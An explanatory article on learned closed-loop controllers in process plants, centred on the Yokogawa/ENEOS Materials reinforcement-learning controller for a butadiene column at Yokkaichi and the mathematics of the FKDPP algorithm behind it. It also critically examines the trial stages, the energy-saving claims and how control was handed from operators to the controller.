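# Reinforcement-learning and neural closed-loop controllers in chemical plants and refineries

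## What does it mean for a learned controller to run part of a plant?

In oil refineries, chemical plants and gas plants, automatic controls make most of the small adjustments that keep operations steady. Traditionally, engineers write the rules for these adjustments. In a learned controller, machine learning fits the rules instead, using the plant's records or training in a simulator. The controller runs in closed loop when its output goes to the plant without a person approving each move. Several companies now report learned controllers running in closed loop during ordinary production, on equipment that includes distillation columns, crude oil units and a gas-treating plant.

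A learned controller that runs part of a plant might adjust a target temperature by half a degree within limits that engineers chose, or it might operate the valves that keep a tower from overflowing. How much the plant relies on it depends on the ordinary controls around it, which are easiest to understand on a single piece of equipment.

### A distillation column and its controls

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures, such as methanol and water. The feed enters partway up a tall vessel. At the bottom, a heat exchanger called the reboiler boils some of the liquid, usually with steam, and the vapour grows richer in methanol as it rises. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called the reflux, runs back down the column and washes water out of the rising vapour.

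More boiling and more reflux give a purer product but use more energy. *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control* (Skogestad, 2006) expresses this trade-off as a cost to minimise, equal to the cost of feed plus the cost of energy minus the value of the products. If the buyer accepts methanol with up to 2% water, the most profitable column delivers almost exactly 2%, because anything purer gives away product. A column running right at that limit will exceed it at the next disturbance, so operators keep a safety margin, which costs money every hour. Much of the financial gain from better control comes from safely reducing that margin.

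Sensors and valves make up the bottom layer. The sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels, but many plants measure purity only in a laboratory, once a shift or once a day. Skogestad counts five flows that the controls can change on a standard column: the reflux, the vapour from the reboiler (through the heat supply), the top product, the bottom product, and the vapour going to the condenser (through the cooling). Engineers use the term "manipulated variable" for a quantity that a controller can change directly, such as one of these flows or the valve behind it.

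The next layer consists of feedback loops, each of which holds one measurement at a target value, its setpoint, by moving one valve. Most use PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, give the standard formula:

output = K × [ e + (sum of errors so far) / τᵢ + τ_d × (e − previous e) ]

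Here e is the present error, the gap between setpoint and measurement, and an engineer tunes K, τᵢ and τ_d. Suppose a tray in the column is 2 degrees too cold, the errors so far add up to 10, and the error has just shrunk from 2.5 to 2. With K at 3, τᵢ at 10 and τ_d at 1, the present error adds 6 points to the steam valve opening and the accumulated error adds 3. The third term subtracts 1.5 because the temperature is already recovering, so the valve opens by 7.5 points in total.

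On the methanol column, one loop holds the liquid level at the bottom, another the level at the condenser, and a third the pressure. The column also needs a fast temperature loop to stop its contents from drifting. Skogestad compares the column to a tank with light material above heavy material, where the boundary between them slowly moves until water breaks through at the top or methanol at the bottom. All these loops run in the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the main computer system for measurement, control and the operators' screens.

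A PID loop handles one measurement at a time, but extra steam changes the column's temperature, pressure and bottom level together. Advanced process control (APC) sits above the loops and coordinates them, usually through model predictive control (MPC). Every minute or so, an MPC program uses a mathematical model of the column to predict how it would respond to many possible sequences of moves. It picks the sequence that best meets its objective within the limits, applies only the first move, then repeats the process with fresh measurements. These moves are normally new setpoints for the PID loops. How well MPC works depends on how accurate its model is. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems that sells a learned alternative, lists rapid vaporisation, large changes in raw material and changes in machinery among the things APC handles badly.

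Production planning is the top layer. Imubit's *Closed-Loop Physical AI for refining and gas processing* describes how a refinery's planning program chooses crude oils and production targets based on near-term prices, and how APC then holds each unit to its targets. Imubit sells learned controllers that operate between those two layers.

Protection against accidents is separate from normal control. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks an action or shuts down equipment when a stated condition is met. For example, one might stop the feed pump when the level is too high. A safety instrumented system goes further, using its own sensors, logic and valves to bring the plant to a safe state whatever the normal controls are doing.

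The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which did not involve AI, shows why the separation matters. Workers restarting a distillation tower pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while the outlet valve stayed closed. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) that the level indicator showed the level falling as the tower overfilled, the backup alarm did not sound, and the tower had no automatic safety device. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. The investigators laid much of the blame on management and cost-cutting. The narrower lesson for control engineering is that any controller, learned or conventional, that relies on a faulty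 level sensor will act on the false reading, and only a separate instrument can catch the error.

### How a controller learns

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. At each step the learning program receives the state, which for the column might be the temperatures, levels, feed rate and outdoor temperature. It chooses an action, such as opening the steam valve by 1%, and then receives a number called the reward. Engineers define in advance how the reward is calculated, adding points for a level near its target and subtracting points for steam use, with a large deduction for product that misses its specification. Training gradually produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state.

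*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which a process has a low, medium or high temperature. When the temperature is medium, the action "high coolant flow" brings it to low nine times in ten. One time in ten, a disturbance keeps it at medium. A policy specifies an action for either outcome, whereas a fixed list of moves would go wrong after the disturbance.

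Because a move can help now and do damage later, training maximises the expected total of all future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that shrinks distant rewards. With one step a minute and γ at 0.99, a reward an hour away counts a little over half as much as an immediate one. The reward also sets the priorities among goals, so if it weights steam savings too heavily relative to a steady level, the best-scoring policy will let the level wander.

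Early in training, the controller's actions are close to random, which would be dangerous on a column full of flammable liquid. Training therefore normally takes place in a simulator, and how well the controller works depends heavily on how closely the simulator matches the plant. Engineers can build a simulator from physics and design data by writing out the mass and heat balances. They can also fit a neural process model, a formula with many adjustable numbers, to the plant's historical data until its predictions match what the plant did next. Researchers often combine the two.

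Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* that the neural version needs less knowledge of the process but may not hold far beyond the conditions in its data. If operators kept the column within a narrow band for five years, the records contain little about what happens outside that band.

Neural models have other uses in a plant. One can serve as an inferential, which continually estimates a quality such as the water content of the methanol between laboratory samples. One can also replace the conventional model inside an MPC program. The resulting controller is only partly learned, because the neural model predicts the plant's response but an ordinary optimiser still calculates the control moves.

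Reinforcement learning does most of its computing during training, whereas MPC does it while the plant is running. An MPC program solves an optimisation problem at every step, while a trained policy only evaluates a formula. The drawback is that reinforcement learning handles limits less well. An MPC program takes "keep the pressure below this value" as an explicit condition on its predicted moves. Lawrence and colleagues rate the equivalent in reinforcement learning as immature, above all for limits on the condition of the process. In their 2025 tutorial, Bloor and colleagues add that the usual framework for constrained learning satisfies limits only on average, which is typically not good enough for engineering. A column that meets its pressure limit on average can still exceed it at times and endanger people nearby.

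It also matters whether the controller keeps learning once it is running the plant. Engineers can freeze a policy before installing it. A frozen policy still reacts to every new measurement, as a PID loop does, but the rule that turns measurements into moves stays the same as the one engineers tested. That rule may suit the plant less well as heat exchangers foul and catalysts age. A controller that continues learning in the plant can adapt to such changes. The survey by Bloor and colleagues describes a method of this sort for batch bioprocesses, in which the controller trains at length on an approximate model and then trains further on the real process. But continued learning generally means trying moves whose outcome is uncertain, and a safety review done before the controller was updated does not cover the updated version.

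A middle course is to replace one fixed version of the controller with another. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes this approach on a column at Yokkaichi, Japan. It reports that a new version of the control model entered service after a maintenance shutdown, and that plant staff were building the next version while keeping the current one as a fallback.

### Three kinds of authority

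A learned controller can advise an operator, write setpoints for the conventional controls, or write valve positions directly. Yokogawa made the same distinctions in its 2022 announcement and used the term "autonomous control" only for the last. Suppose the controller on the methanol column misjudges an unusual feed and calls for far too much steam.

In advisory operation, the controller only suggests moves on a screen, and an operator decides whether to enter them. An experienced operator will probably ignore a bad suggestion, so it won't affect the plant. But this protection depends on the operator's attention, and after several months of good suggestions an operator may start entering them without much thought.

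If the controller writes setpoints, its mistake might be a target temperature 5 degrees too high. The PID loop then opens the steam valve until the tray reaches that temperature. Too much water goes up the column, and the plant must reprocess, downgrade or discard the off-spec methanol. The level and pressure loops keep working, and engineers can restrict the range of setpoints that the system will accept. If the setpoint goes to an APC program instead, that program's own limits also apply. In Skogestad's analysis, the temperature setpoint has a large lasting effect on what the column produces, while the two level setpoints have no lasting effect.

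Direct control of valves removes that cushion. If the controller opens the steam valve too far, vapour can rise fast enough to hold liquid up inside the column, a condition called flooding, and the separation fails. If it closes the bottom outlet too far, the liquid level rises, as it did at Texas City. In either case, no PID loop on the valve corrects the error. The remaining safeguards are any limits engineers have placed on the controller's output, the alarms, the interlocks, the safety instrumented system and an operator who can switch the controller off.

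Letting a learned controller set valves directly is not always the riskier choice. At Yokkaichi, operators had been setting the two valves by hand, so the controller replaced manual control rather than a working automatic loop.

### From simulator to standing authority

Companies usually put a learned controller in charge in stages. They first train it in a simulator, then review it on paper. For the Yokkaichi project, Yokogawa lists checks against past operating data, covering whether the control was stable and what it did when problems occurred, and then checks against live data, including whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Past data provides only a limited test because it shows what the column did after the operator's move, not what it would have done after a different one.

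Advisory operation closes part of that gap because the real column responds to the controller's proposals, though only to those a person accepts. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored trade article in Control Global, reports that this stage lasted six months at Yokkaichi, with operators entering the moves they accepted. Imubit describes its advisory mode as a stage on the way to closed loop.

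In a supervised trial, the controller acts for a limited period without waiting for approval, while operators watch, ready to take over. When the trial ends, somebody must decide whether to continue. Standing authority has no end date, and closed loop becomes the normal way to run the unit. Operators can still stop the controller, but they need a reason to do so.

### The main reported deployments

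The synthetic-rubber maker ENEOS Materials uses a Yokogawa controller to set two valves on a butadiene purification column at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption in March 2023. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several controllers built on the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), operate the acid gas removal section of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation* (2023) describes a system that the refiner ENEOS and the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks developed together and have run on a butadiene extraction unit at Kawasaki since January 2023. A year later, the two companies began continuous AI operation of the same refinery's crude distillation unit, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation*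 (2024). Imubit says more than 100 of its controllers, which write to a plant's existing APC or directly to its DCS, run in closed loop worldwide, in refineries and in other industries such as chemicals, cement and mining.

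## How did one distillation column in Yokkaichi come under routine AI control?

The Yokkaichi column purifies butadiene, which goes into synthetic rubber for tyres, seals and hoses. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as some of the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so separating them takes steady heat and close attention. When the project began, the plant belonged to the chemical company JSR. JSR then sold its synthetic-rubber business to the refiner ENEOS, and on 1 April 2022 the business became ENEOS Materials. Production Team 3, which was responsible for the column, worked on the project under both owners.

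### Two valves, every 15 minutes

The column's reboiler runs partly on low-cost waste heat from the plant's other processes, and steam supplies the rest. Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the supply of waste heat varies, so operators had to balance the two sources. Rain and sudden changes in air temperature also disturbed the column. Any change in heating alters how fast liquid boils off at the bottom, which changes the level there. According to Yokogawa, swings in the level can harm product quality.

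An operator could keep the level steady by relying on steam, which is dependable but expensive. Using as much waste heat as possible saved money but exposed the column to fluctuations in the waste-heat supply.

JSR described the problem in March 2022 to a council on high-pressure gas safety, where companies report to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). According to the minutes, METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第３回）議事録* (2022), the company had already tried to automate the job with PID control and with APC. Both failed because of outside disturbances and unsteady recovered heat, and operators kept setting two reboiler valves by hand. The minutes contain no dates or test results for those attempts, so it is hard to judge how thorough they were.

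Operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's coverage of a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials. A member of the plant team told Yokogawa that a person cannot operate both valves at the same time, so operators had to adjust them one after the other while watching the level.

### Who proposed it, and why this column

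In 2020 Keiichiro Kobuchi, a manager at Yokogawa's digital subsidiary, approached JSR to find out whether Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning algorithm, FKDPP, could control a real plant directly. He already knew Masataka Masutani, JSR's head of production engineering, from serving with him on the committee that wrote METI's guidelines for evaluating the reliability of AI in plant safety. According to Yokogawa, Masutani and his colleagues immediately thought of the butadiene unit.

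Sakura later explained to Control Global's audience the plant's criteria for choosing a process. The team did not want to replace PID or APC where they worked well. It looked for a process that still needed frequent operator action, had a clear control objective and useful data, and mattered for stability, quality and energy use. These criteria were sensible for a first project, but they also meant that every later comparison measured the learned controller against an operator who adjusted two valves alongside other work.

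METI paid part of the cost through an advanced industrial safety subsidy, which supported 31 projects and was funded from a 2020 supplementary budget. METI's casebook drawn from those projects, *令和２年度 産業保安高度化推進事業 スマート保安事例集*, gives this project's aims as automating more of the butadiene process and improving safety and productivity. It also describes two pieces of supporting software, one to monitor the state of the process and one to measure how well the AI control was working.

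Work started in August 2020. Because of the pandemic, JSR and Yokogawa met online every week, exchanged data electronically and first met in person at the final debriefing. JSR supplied the plant, the process information and the problem to solve. According to Yokogawa (2022), JSR was also responsible for evaluating the controller's safety and determining the safety arrangements a real plant would need. Yokogawa planned the project and built and maintained the AI system.

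### Simulator, live data, then hand entry

JSR, which told the council that safety was its first concern, numbered the stages from 0 to 4.

In step 0 the team built a simulated column from design data and compared its behaviour with the real column's records. In step 1 the controller learned on that simulator, which could run through a month of plant time in a day. The team repeated the training several times, compared the trained controllers (which both companies call "models") with past data and kept the best one.

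In step 2, the team moved the system to the plant but gave it no control. The system received live measurements, and engineers and plant workers checked what it would have done. They also fed it two years of past data. According to Yokogawa, one test was whether the product would stay within specification. Sakura adds that the team sent a model back to training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

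In step 3, during 2021, operators began entering the controller's recommended valve positions by hand. This exposed faults that the simulator and replayed data had not removed. JSR told METI's council that product quality varied too much and the level at the bottom of the column swung too widely. The team analysed the model's behaviour and modified the model, and the column became steadier. Some readings were still higher than they had been under the operators. The minutes do not identify these readings, which could be the level or a measure of quality. The team chose the model with the least variation for the next step.

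These faults are some of the most useful evidence in this history because they show that the stage worked as intended. The controller had passed its tests in a simulator and on two years of replayed data, but it still handled the real column badly in two respects. People caught both faults while every move still required human action.

Sources disagree on how long the hand-entry stage lasted. About a month after the closed-loop trial ended, JSR told the council that the stage had taken three months. In 2026, Sakura put it at six. The longer figure may include the live-data checks of step 2, or pauses while engineers reworked the model, but neither account explains the difference. JSR's account is the better record of the hand entry because it dates from the time and describes the stages separately. If operators worked at their usual pace, even three months meant more than 8,000 rounds of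 proposals.

### Thirty-five days without touching the valves

Hasegawa writes in Chemical Processing that, to pass the trial, the column had to run entirely under the controller for at least 30 days before a scheduled maintenance shutdown. In these accounts, neither company discloses any other numerical threshold for any stage. More broadly, success meant a stable process that ran itself, continuously made on-spec product and drew its energy mainly from waste heat.

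The controller ran in closed loop from 17 January to 21 February 2022, or 35 days (840 hours). Operators making one round of adjustments every 15 minutes would have made 3,360 rounds in that time, or up to 6,720 valve settings if they moved both valves in every round. These figures are estimates of the manual work that the trial replaced. The controller may have adjusted the valves more or less often.

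JSR reported that nobody adjusted the two valves by hand at any point. The readings again tended to run high, but not by enough to affect quality. All the product met specification, and the company shipped it.

One member of the plant team told Yokogawa that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because the controller was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Another answer in the same interview, to a question about staff concerns, was that they had "no worries at all", since the plant had safety instrumentation and could return to normal DCS operation if something went wrong.

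Both answers may be honest, since they came from people with different jobs. A manager can feel at ease because the fallback exists, while the operator on shift has to decide when to use it. Operators could switch the controller off, but several called someone first. The 30-day target may have contributed, because stopping in the third week would have meant failing the test. Yokogawa does not report what the column was doing when they called or what they were told. The run was continuous, so nobody stopped the controller.

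The 35 days therefore show that the controller could run the column through winter weather without a human adjustment, but not how often an experienced operator, free to act alone, would have stepped in.

### Did the same model survive the shutdown?

The trial ended because the plant closed for its regular maintenance. What happened next depends on which account one reads.

When the two companies announced the controller's formal adoption in March 2023, they listed robustness among its benefits. Engineers had modified the plant during a routine shutdown, and according to Yokogawa "the same AI control model could remain in use" afterwards. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, made the same point in the announcement. But according to Yokogawa's later customer story, a new version of the model with "even higher stability"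 started work in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. Yokogawa had modified the model using the trial results and data analyses from ENEOS Materials.

The two accounts almost certainly concern the same shutdown, since each places it between the 35-day trial and the year of operation that followed, and neither mentions another. A third source, METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第 4 回） 議事録* (2023), confirms the replacement. It records ENEOS Materials' annual update to the safety council on 17 March 2023, two weeks before the adoption announcement. The company reported that after the plant restarted, AI control stopped temporarily while the team replaced the model.

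The order of events in that update suggests one way to reconcile the accounts. The trial model may have been put back into use when the plant restarted, and shown to still work on the modified column, before the new version replaced it. *Refining India 2025* (2025), from the refining trade publication PTQ, is consistent with this reading because it describes the model resuming control after the restart without retraining. Alternatively, "the same model" may have loosely meant the same design with revised training. The council minutes give no month for the replacement, so they don't rule out a second change later in the year.

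So the event can be settled, but not how long the trial model ran on the modified plant, or whether it ran there at all. Any such run must have been shorter than the period from the end of the trial to the end of April 2022, which was less than ten weeks and included the shutdown. A few weeks of operation would be weak evidence that the model was robust to plant changes. In late March 2022, JSR told the council that it still had to find out how far changes in equipment would affect the model.

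If the new version started in April, the results for summer heat and for most of the following year reflect its performance, not that of the model that passed the 35-day test.

### From field test to adoption

The two companies continued to call the operation a field test throughout the next year. The plant ran through an outdoor temperature difference of about 40°C between winter and summer and daily changes in feed composition. Yokogawa reported stable levels, high quality and no problems.

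ENEOS Materials told the council that AI control ran more than 95% of the time over the year, even with the pause to change the model. This figure was not in the adoption announcement. It is high for a new kind of controller, but it still allows for up to 18 days a year out of closed loop. The minutes contain no breakdown of that time by cause, and it is unclear from them whether the calculation includes the maintenance shutdown.

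On 30 March 2023, ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa announced an agreement to officially adopt the controller, which gave it standing authority over the two valves. They cited the year of stable operation, the energy savings and the lighter workload. Masutani, by then head of production technology at ENEOS Materials, stressed that neither seasonal changes nor regular maintenance had disrupted the system.

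The announcement gives no threshold for adopting the controller, and thresholds are also missing for most of the earlier decisions. JSR and Yokogawa have described how they chose between models, but not how much variation in level or quality would have disqualified one, how many they rejected, or how large an energy saving had to be before they counted it as clear. They named the companies responsible for each kind of work, but not the person at the plant who authorised the move from hand entry to closed loop. The software that measured the controller's performance presumably held much of the relevant data.

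METI selected the project for funding and heard annual progress reports, but the published record contains no decision by the ministry to approve closed-loop operation. In July 2025, a METI panel found that the Yokkaichi plant met the requirements for "B" certification, a general status for operators with strong safety management, according to METI's *第５回高圧ガス高度保安認定検討会 議事要旨* (2025). This finding provides little information about the controller, which the summary does not mention. Under the scheme that METI outlined to the council in 2023, B certification called for technology that makes field work more efficient. Only the higher "A" level also called for technology that improves decision-making, the heading under which ENEOS Materials had reported its AI control.

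### What the 40% covers

The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions. This figure first appeared in the 2023 announcement of the system's adoption. The 2022 announcement of the trial had claimed an energy saving but gave no number. The main text of the 2023 announcement compares the result with "conventional manual control". A footnote in Yokogawa's release defines the baseline more precisely as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level and the corresponding emissions.

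That baseline excludes steam used elsewhere on the site, any steam the column used for other purposes, and the waste heat. Excluding the waste heat matters because the controller was supposed to use more of it. If recovered heat replaces steam, steam use can fall by 40% while the column's total heat consumption falls by much less, or not at all. This still saves energy if the waste heat would otherwise have gone unused.

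In a hypothetical plant that uses 100 tonnes of steam an hour, 10 of them to maintain the level, a 40% cut in the steam used for the level would save 4 tonnes an hour, or 4% of the plant's steam. The companies gave no tonnages, so readers cannot calculate the actual plant-wide saving. The companies also did not state in the announcement which months they compared, or whether they corrected for feed rate, weather and the amount of waste heat available. The emissions figure follows from the steam figure, so it is not an independent result.

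Later versions lost the footnote. Yokogawa's customer story lists a "reduction of steam usage by 40%" with no baseline attached.

### Level, quality and labour

The plant team told Yokogawa that its model keeps the level within plus or minus 5% of the target. If those percentages refer to the range of the level gauge, a target of 50% means that the level stays between 45% and 55%. The team wants to narrow the band to about 2%, which it expects would further reduce the operators' workload. Nobody has given the band that operators held by hand, so we can't tell whether the controller holds the level more tightly than they did, or about as well while using less steam. The wide swings during hand entry, and the high readings afterwards, suggest that keeping the level steadier than the operators did was not easy.

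Both companies present the absence of off-spec product as a benefit of the trial, but the column could also have run for five weeks without an off-spec batch under the operators. Hasegawa acknowledges in Chemical Processing that the process could already make on-spec product most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets, and that the trial's output equalled "average periods of normal unit operation". The year that followed is a stronger test because rare upsets had more time to occur. However, the companies have not reported how many hours of off-spec production the column had in a typical year before, so any improvement cannot be measured.

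The estimate of saved labour, about 70 person-days a year, comes from METI's casebook. It was a forecast made before the closed-loop trial, and no later source reports a measured figure. The forecast is at least consistent with the operators' routine. Assuming eight-hour days, 70 person-days is 560 hours, or just under a minute for each of the roughly 35,000 rounds of adjustment in a year.

A control-room position staffed around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, so the controller would free about 6% of that time, too little for any plant to cut a job. Operators benefit more from having fewer interruptions, because they no longer have to do a task every 15 minutes through every night shift. The 2023 announcement lists reduced mental stress among the benefits, which seems plausible, but it gives no measurement.

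### Routine operation since 2023

By 2026 Sakura could report more than four years of operation, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model. The count evidently starts with the trial in early 2022. People have maintained and updated the system during that time, as they would other plant equipment, so the record does not show that a single set of trained rules ran unchanged for four years. A history of how many versions have run since April 2022, and how each performed after a shutdown, would be a much better test of robustness than the disputed first restart, but ENEOS Materials has not provided one.

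The operators' attitude has changed. The team member who took the phone calls said they now feel comfortable leaving the valves to the controller. Others told Yokogawa that they learn from watching it, because it sometimes makes moves that no person would think of. One put its reliability at "100%". These comments come from a customer story on the vendor's website, which is unlikely to include complaints, but the detail about the calls gives the account some credibility.

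The staff's belief that the controller is 100% reliable is also odd, because the same team was working to replace it with a better one. In practice, their confidence seems to rest on being able to fall back on the current model and manual operation. Manual operation requires operators who can still balance waste heat against steam by hand, and they get far less practice after four years without the 15-minute routine. Neither company has described how it maintains that skill, or what behaviour by the controller would lead the plant to take control away from it.

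## How does the algorithm behind the Yokkaichi controller learn?

The Yokkaichi controller learned to set two valves using an algorithm that began in robotics. *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States* (Cui, 2017), a doctoral thesis at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, describes how a robot hand learned to unscrew a bottle cap using Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (KDPP). Yokogawa and the institute adapted the algorithm for chemical plants in 2018 and named the new version Factorial KDPP. Dynamic policy programming makes the learning more stable, the kernel limits how much data the program has to keep, and the factorial step limits how many combinations of valve moves it has to compare.

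### Changing the policy a little at a time

A learning program with little data can easily ruin a good policy. Suppose opening the steam valve happens to go well over a few dozen tries in a situation where it usually goes badly. If the program rewrites its policy based on those tries, it will collect its next data with a worse policy in less familiar conditions, and its estimates may get even worse.

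Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, reduce this risk by putting a price on change. Ignoring later rewards for the moment, each round looks for the new policy with the highest value of

expected reward − (1/η) × KL(new policy, old policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the actions, where p is an action's new probability and q its old one. Engineers choose the positive number η, and a smaller η increases the penalty for changing the probabilities.

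Suppose a valve has three possible moves: opening earns a reward of 2, holding earns 1 and closing earns 0. The old policy picks each move a third of the time. Switching to "always open" would raise the expected reward from 1 to 2, but the divergence from the old policy would be 1.10. With η at 0.5, the penalty is 2.20, so the score is −0.20. The policy with the best score, 1.16, opens the valve 51% of the time, holds it 31% of the time and closes it the rest of the time.

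The new policy then becomes the old one, and the process repeats. Azar and colleagues turn this into a running score Ψ, the "action preference", for each action a in each state x:

Ψₖ₊₁(x, a) = Ψₖ(x, a) + r(x, a) + γ × [average of MΨₖ(x′)] − MΨₖ(x)

Here k counts the rounds, r is the reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and x′ is the next state, averaged over the states that might follow. The softmax operator M gives the average preference in a state, weighting each action by its probability under the current policy:

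MΨₖ(x) = sum over actions of πₖ(a|x) × Ψₖ(x, a)

πₖ(a|x) = exp(η × Ψₖ(x, a)) / sum over actions b of exp(η × Ψₖ(x, b))

The second formula gives the policy, where πₖ(a|x) is the probability of action a in state x. Actions with higher preferences are more likely, and a large η makes the policy almost always choose the action with the highest preference.

The first term on the right of the update carries earlier evidence forward. In the valve example, with γ at 0 and all preferences starting at 0, the preference for opening is 2 higher than the preference for closing after one round and 4 higher after two. If misleading data in the third round give closing a reward of 2 and opening 0, the gap shrinks to 2 and opening is still preferred. A method that kept only the latest estimate would switch to closing.

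Azar and colleagues prove a general version of this. In dynamic policy programming, the guaranteed limit on long-run loss depends on the average error over all rounds, so random errors can cancel out, whereas the limit for the standard methods they consider depends on the largest error in any round. The theorem therefore explains why random errors do less harm in dynamic policy programming. But the limit is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the average error, or 19,800 times when γ is 0.99, which is too loose to be much help in predicting how well a particular controller will perform.

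It also does not protect against an error that is in the same direction every round. If a simulated column boils too easily, more training on it will not reveal the mistake. Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan said in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that FKDPP's design avoids "overdependency on simulator accuracy". The mathematics supports that claim only for random noise. The level swings during hand entry at Yokkaichi are what one would expect from a consistent error in the simulator.

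The 2010 paper tested the idea on artificial problems. On a chain of 2,500 states, with equal computing time, its algorithm finished with an average error of 0.05, compared with 4.08 for the best version of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method. On a 50-by-50 grid, the errors were 0.32 and 1.46. The tests allowed 100,000 samples for every state-action pair, far more than a plant could supply. They also set η to infinity, so the policy always chose the action with the highest preference. The advantage therefore came from accumulating preferences rather than from making the choice of action less abrupt.

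### Judging new situations by their likeness to old ones

Temperatures and levels vary continuously, so no program can keep a separate preference for every state of a column. It has to estimate most of them from situations it has already met. A kernel is a function that scores how alike two situations are. In Cui's tests it was

similarity = exp(−d²/ρ²)

where d is the distance between two combinations of state and action, and ρ controls how fast the similarity fades. Identical combinations score 1. The preference for an action in a new state is then a weighted sum of its similarities to stored samples:

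Ψ(x, a) ≈ α₁ × (similarity to sample 1) + α₂ × (similarity to sample 2) + …

Each round of learning recalculates the weights α by solving a set of linear equations.

If the program stored every sample, the sum would keep growing. Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2014) point out in *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this growth makes the basic kernel method require too much computation for large problems. KDPP adds a sample to its reference set only if the existing set represents it poorly. When the set contains one sample, the test value is 1 minus the square of the new sample's similarity to it. A new sample with a similarity of 0.99 scores 0.02, so the program leaves it out because the score is below 0.025, the threshold Cui used in several tests. A sample with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.19, so the program adds it.

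For a simulated robot arm with five joints, KDPP needed fewer than 200 reference functions, while a regular grid would have needed about 1.24 million. Choosing the threshold still takes judgement, because the algorithm kept a single sample and learned nothing useful at the loosest setting Cui tried, and kept about 674 samples at the tightest.

Cui also compared KDPP with two methods that used kernels but did not penalize changes to the policy. With a two-joint arm, all three succeeded in at least 84% of runs. With 40 joints, KDPP succeeded in 77%, and the others in 22% and 2%. This is good evidence that gradual policy changes and kernels work well together, though a simulated arm lacks a distillation column's long delays.

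KDPP is therefore a kernel method, not a deep neural network. It has one layer of weights, each attached to a sample that an engineer can look up. A deep network has many layers of adjustable weights, which training tunes through a long series of small corrections.

### One choice per valve

For every sample, the program must work out the preferences for all available actions, and the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of valves that can move at once. Five valves that can each open, hold or close have 3⁵ = 243 joint actions, and ten valves have 59,049. Cui had the same problem with a 20-joint arm. Five moves per joint would have produced more than 10 trillion joint actions, so the arm moved only one joint at a time.

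A plant sometimes has to move several valves at once. The factorial step keeps a separate set of action preferences for each valve and calculates the probability of a joint action as the product of the separate probabilities. With three possible moves per valve, five valves then need 5 × 3 = 15 preferences per state instead of 3⁵ = 243. The Yokkaichi controller has only two valves, so with three moves each, the number of preferences per state would fall only from 9 to 6. The factorial step therefore matters much less there than it would in a controller for a whole plant.

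The split makes it harder to learn moves that work only in combination. Suppose a column is running steadily on steam while spare waste heat is available. In this invented example, opening the waste-heat valve and closing the steam valve together earns a reward of 8, leaving both alone earns 5, and making only one of the changes earns 2, because the column becomes too hot or too cold. A program that scores joint actions can find the best combination directly. With separate preferences, opening the waste-heat valve raises the expected reward only if the steam valve is already being closed more than a third of the time. If the program has learned to leave both valves alone, it may keep doing so.

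The split policy can still carry out the combined move if both valves receive the same readings, so the hard part is discovering that move. *Local Control Is All You Need* describes one remedy: dividing control of a large system among local policies that share their actions and exchange messages. In tests on robots and a simulated chemical plant, this method scored higher than the alternatives and needed less data.

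### A simulated plant and three tanks of water

Researchers tested the family of algorithms on a simulated plant and a small water rig between 2018 and 2020, before work at Yokkaichi began. The simulated plant makes vinyl acetate monomer, an ingredient of paints and adhesives, and is a common benchmark for control methods. *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2018) used this simulation to introduce FKDPP at a conference of the engineering society IEEE. According to Yokogawa, the conference recognised FKDPP as the first reinforcement-learning AI that could be used in plant management. Simulation alone could not show that this promising idea was ready for a real plant.

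The same group's follow-up journal paper, *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), used a commercial simulator and another algorithm from the family, Factorial Fast-food Dynamic Policy Programming. This algorithm keeps the split between valves but replaces the kernel with a faster approximation. It learned a stable policy that increased output and, according to the paper's abstract, performed comparably to a state-of-the-art model-based controller.

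The paper stresses that the algorithm needed no knowledge of the plant model, meaning that nobody gave it the model's equations. But it learned by acting on a simulator, which somebody had to build from those equations.

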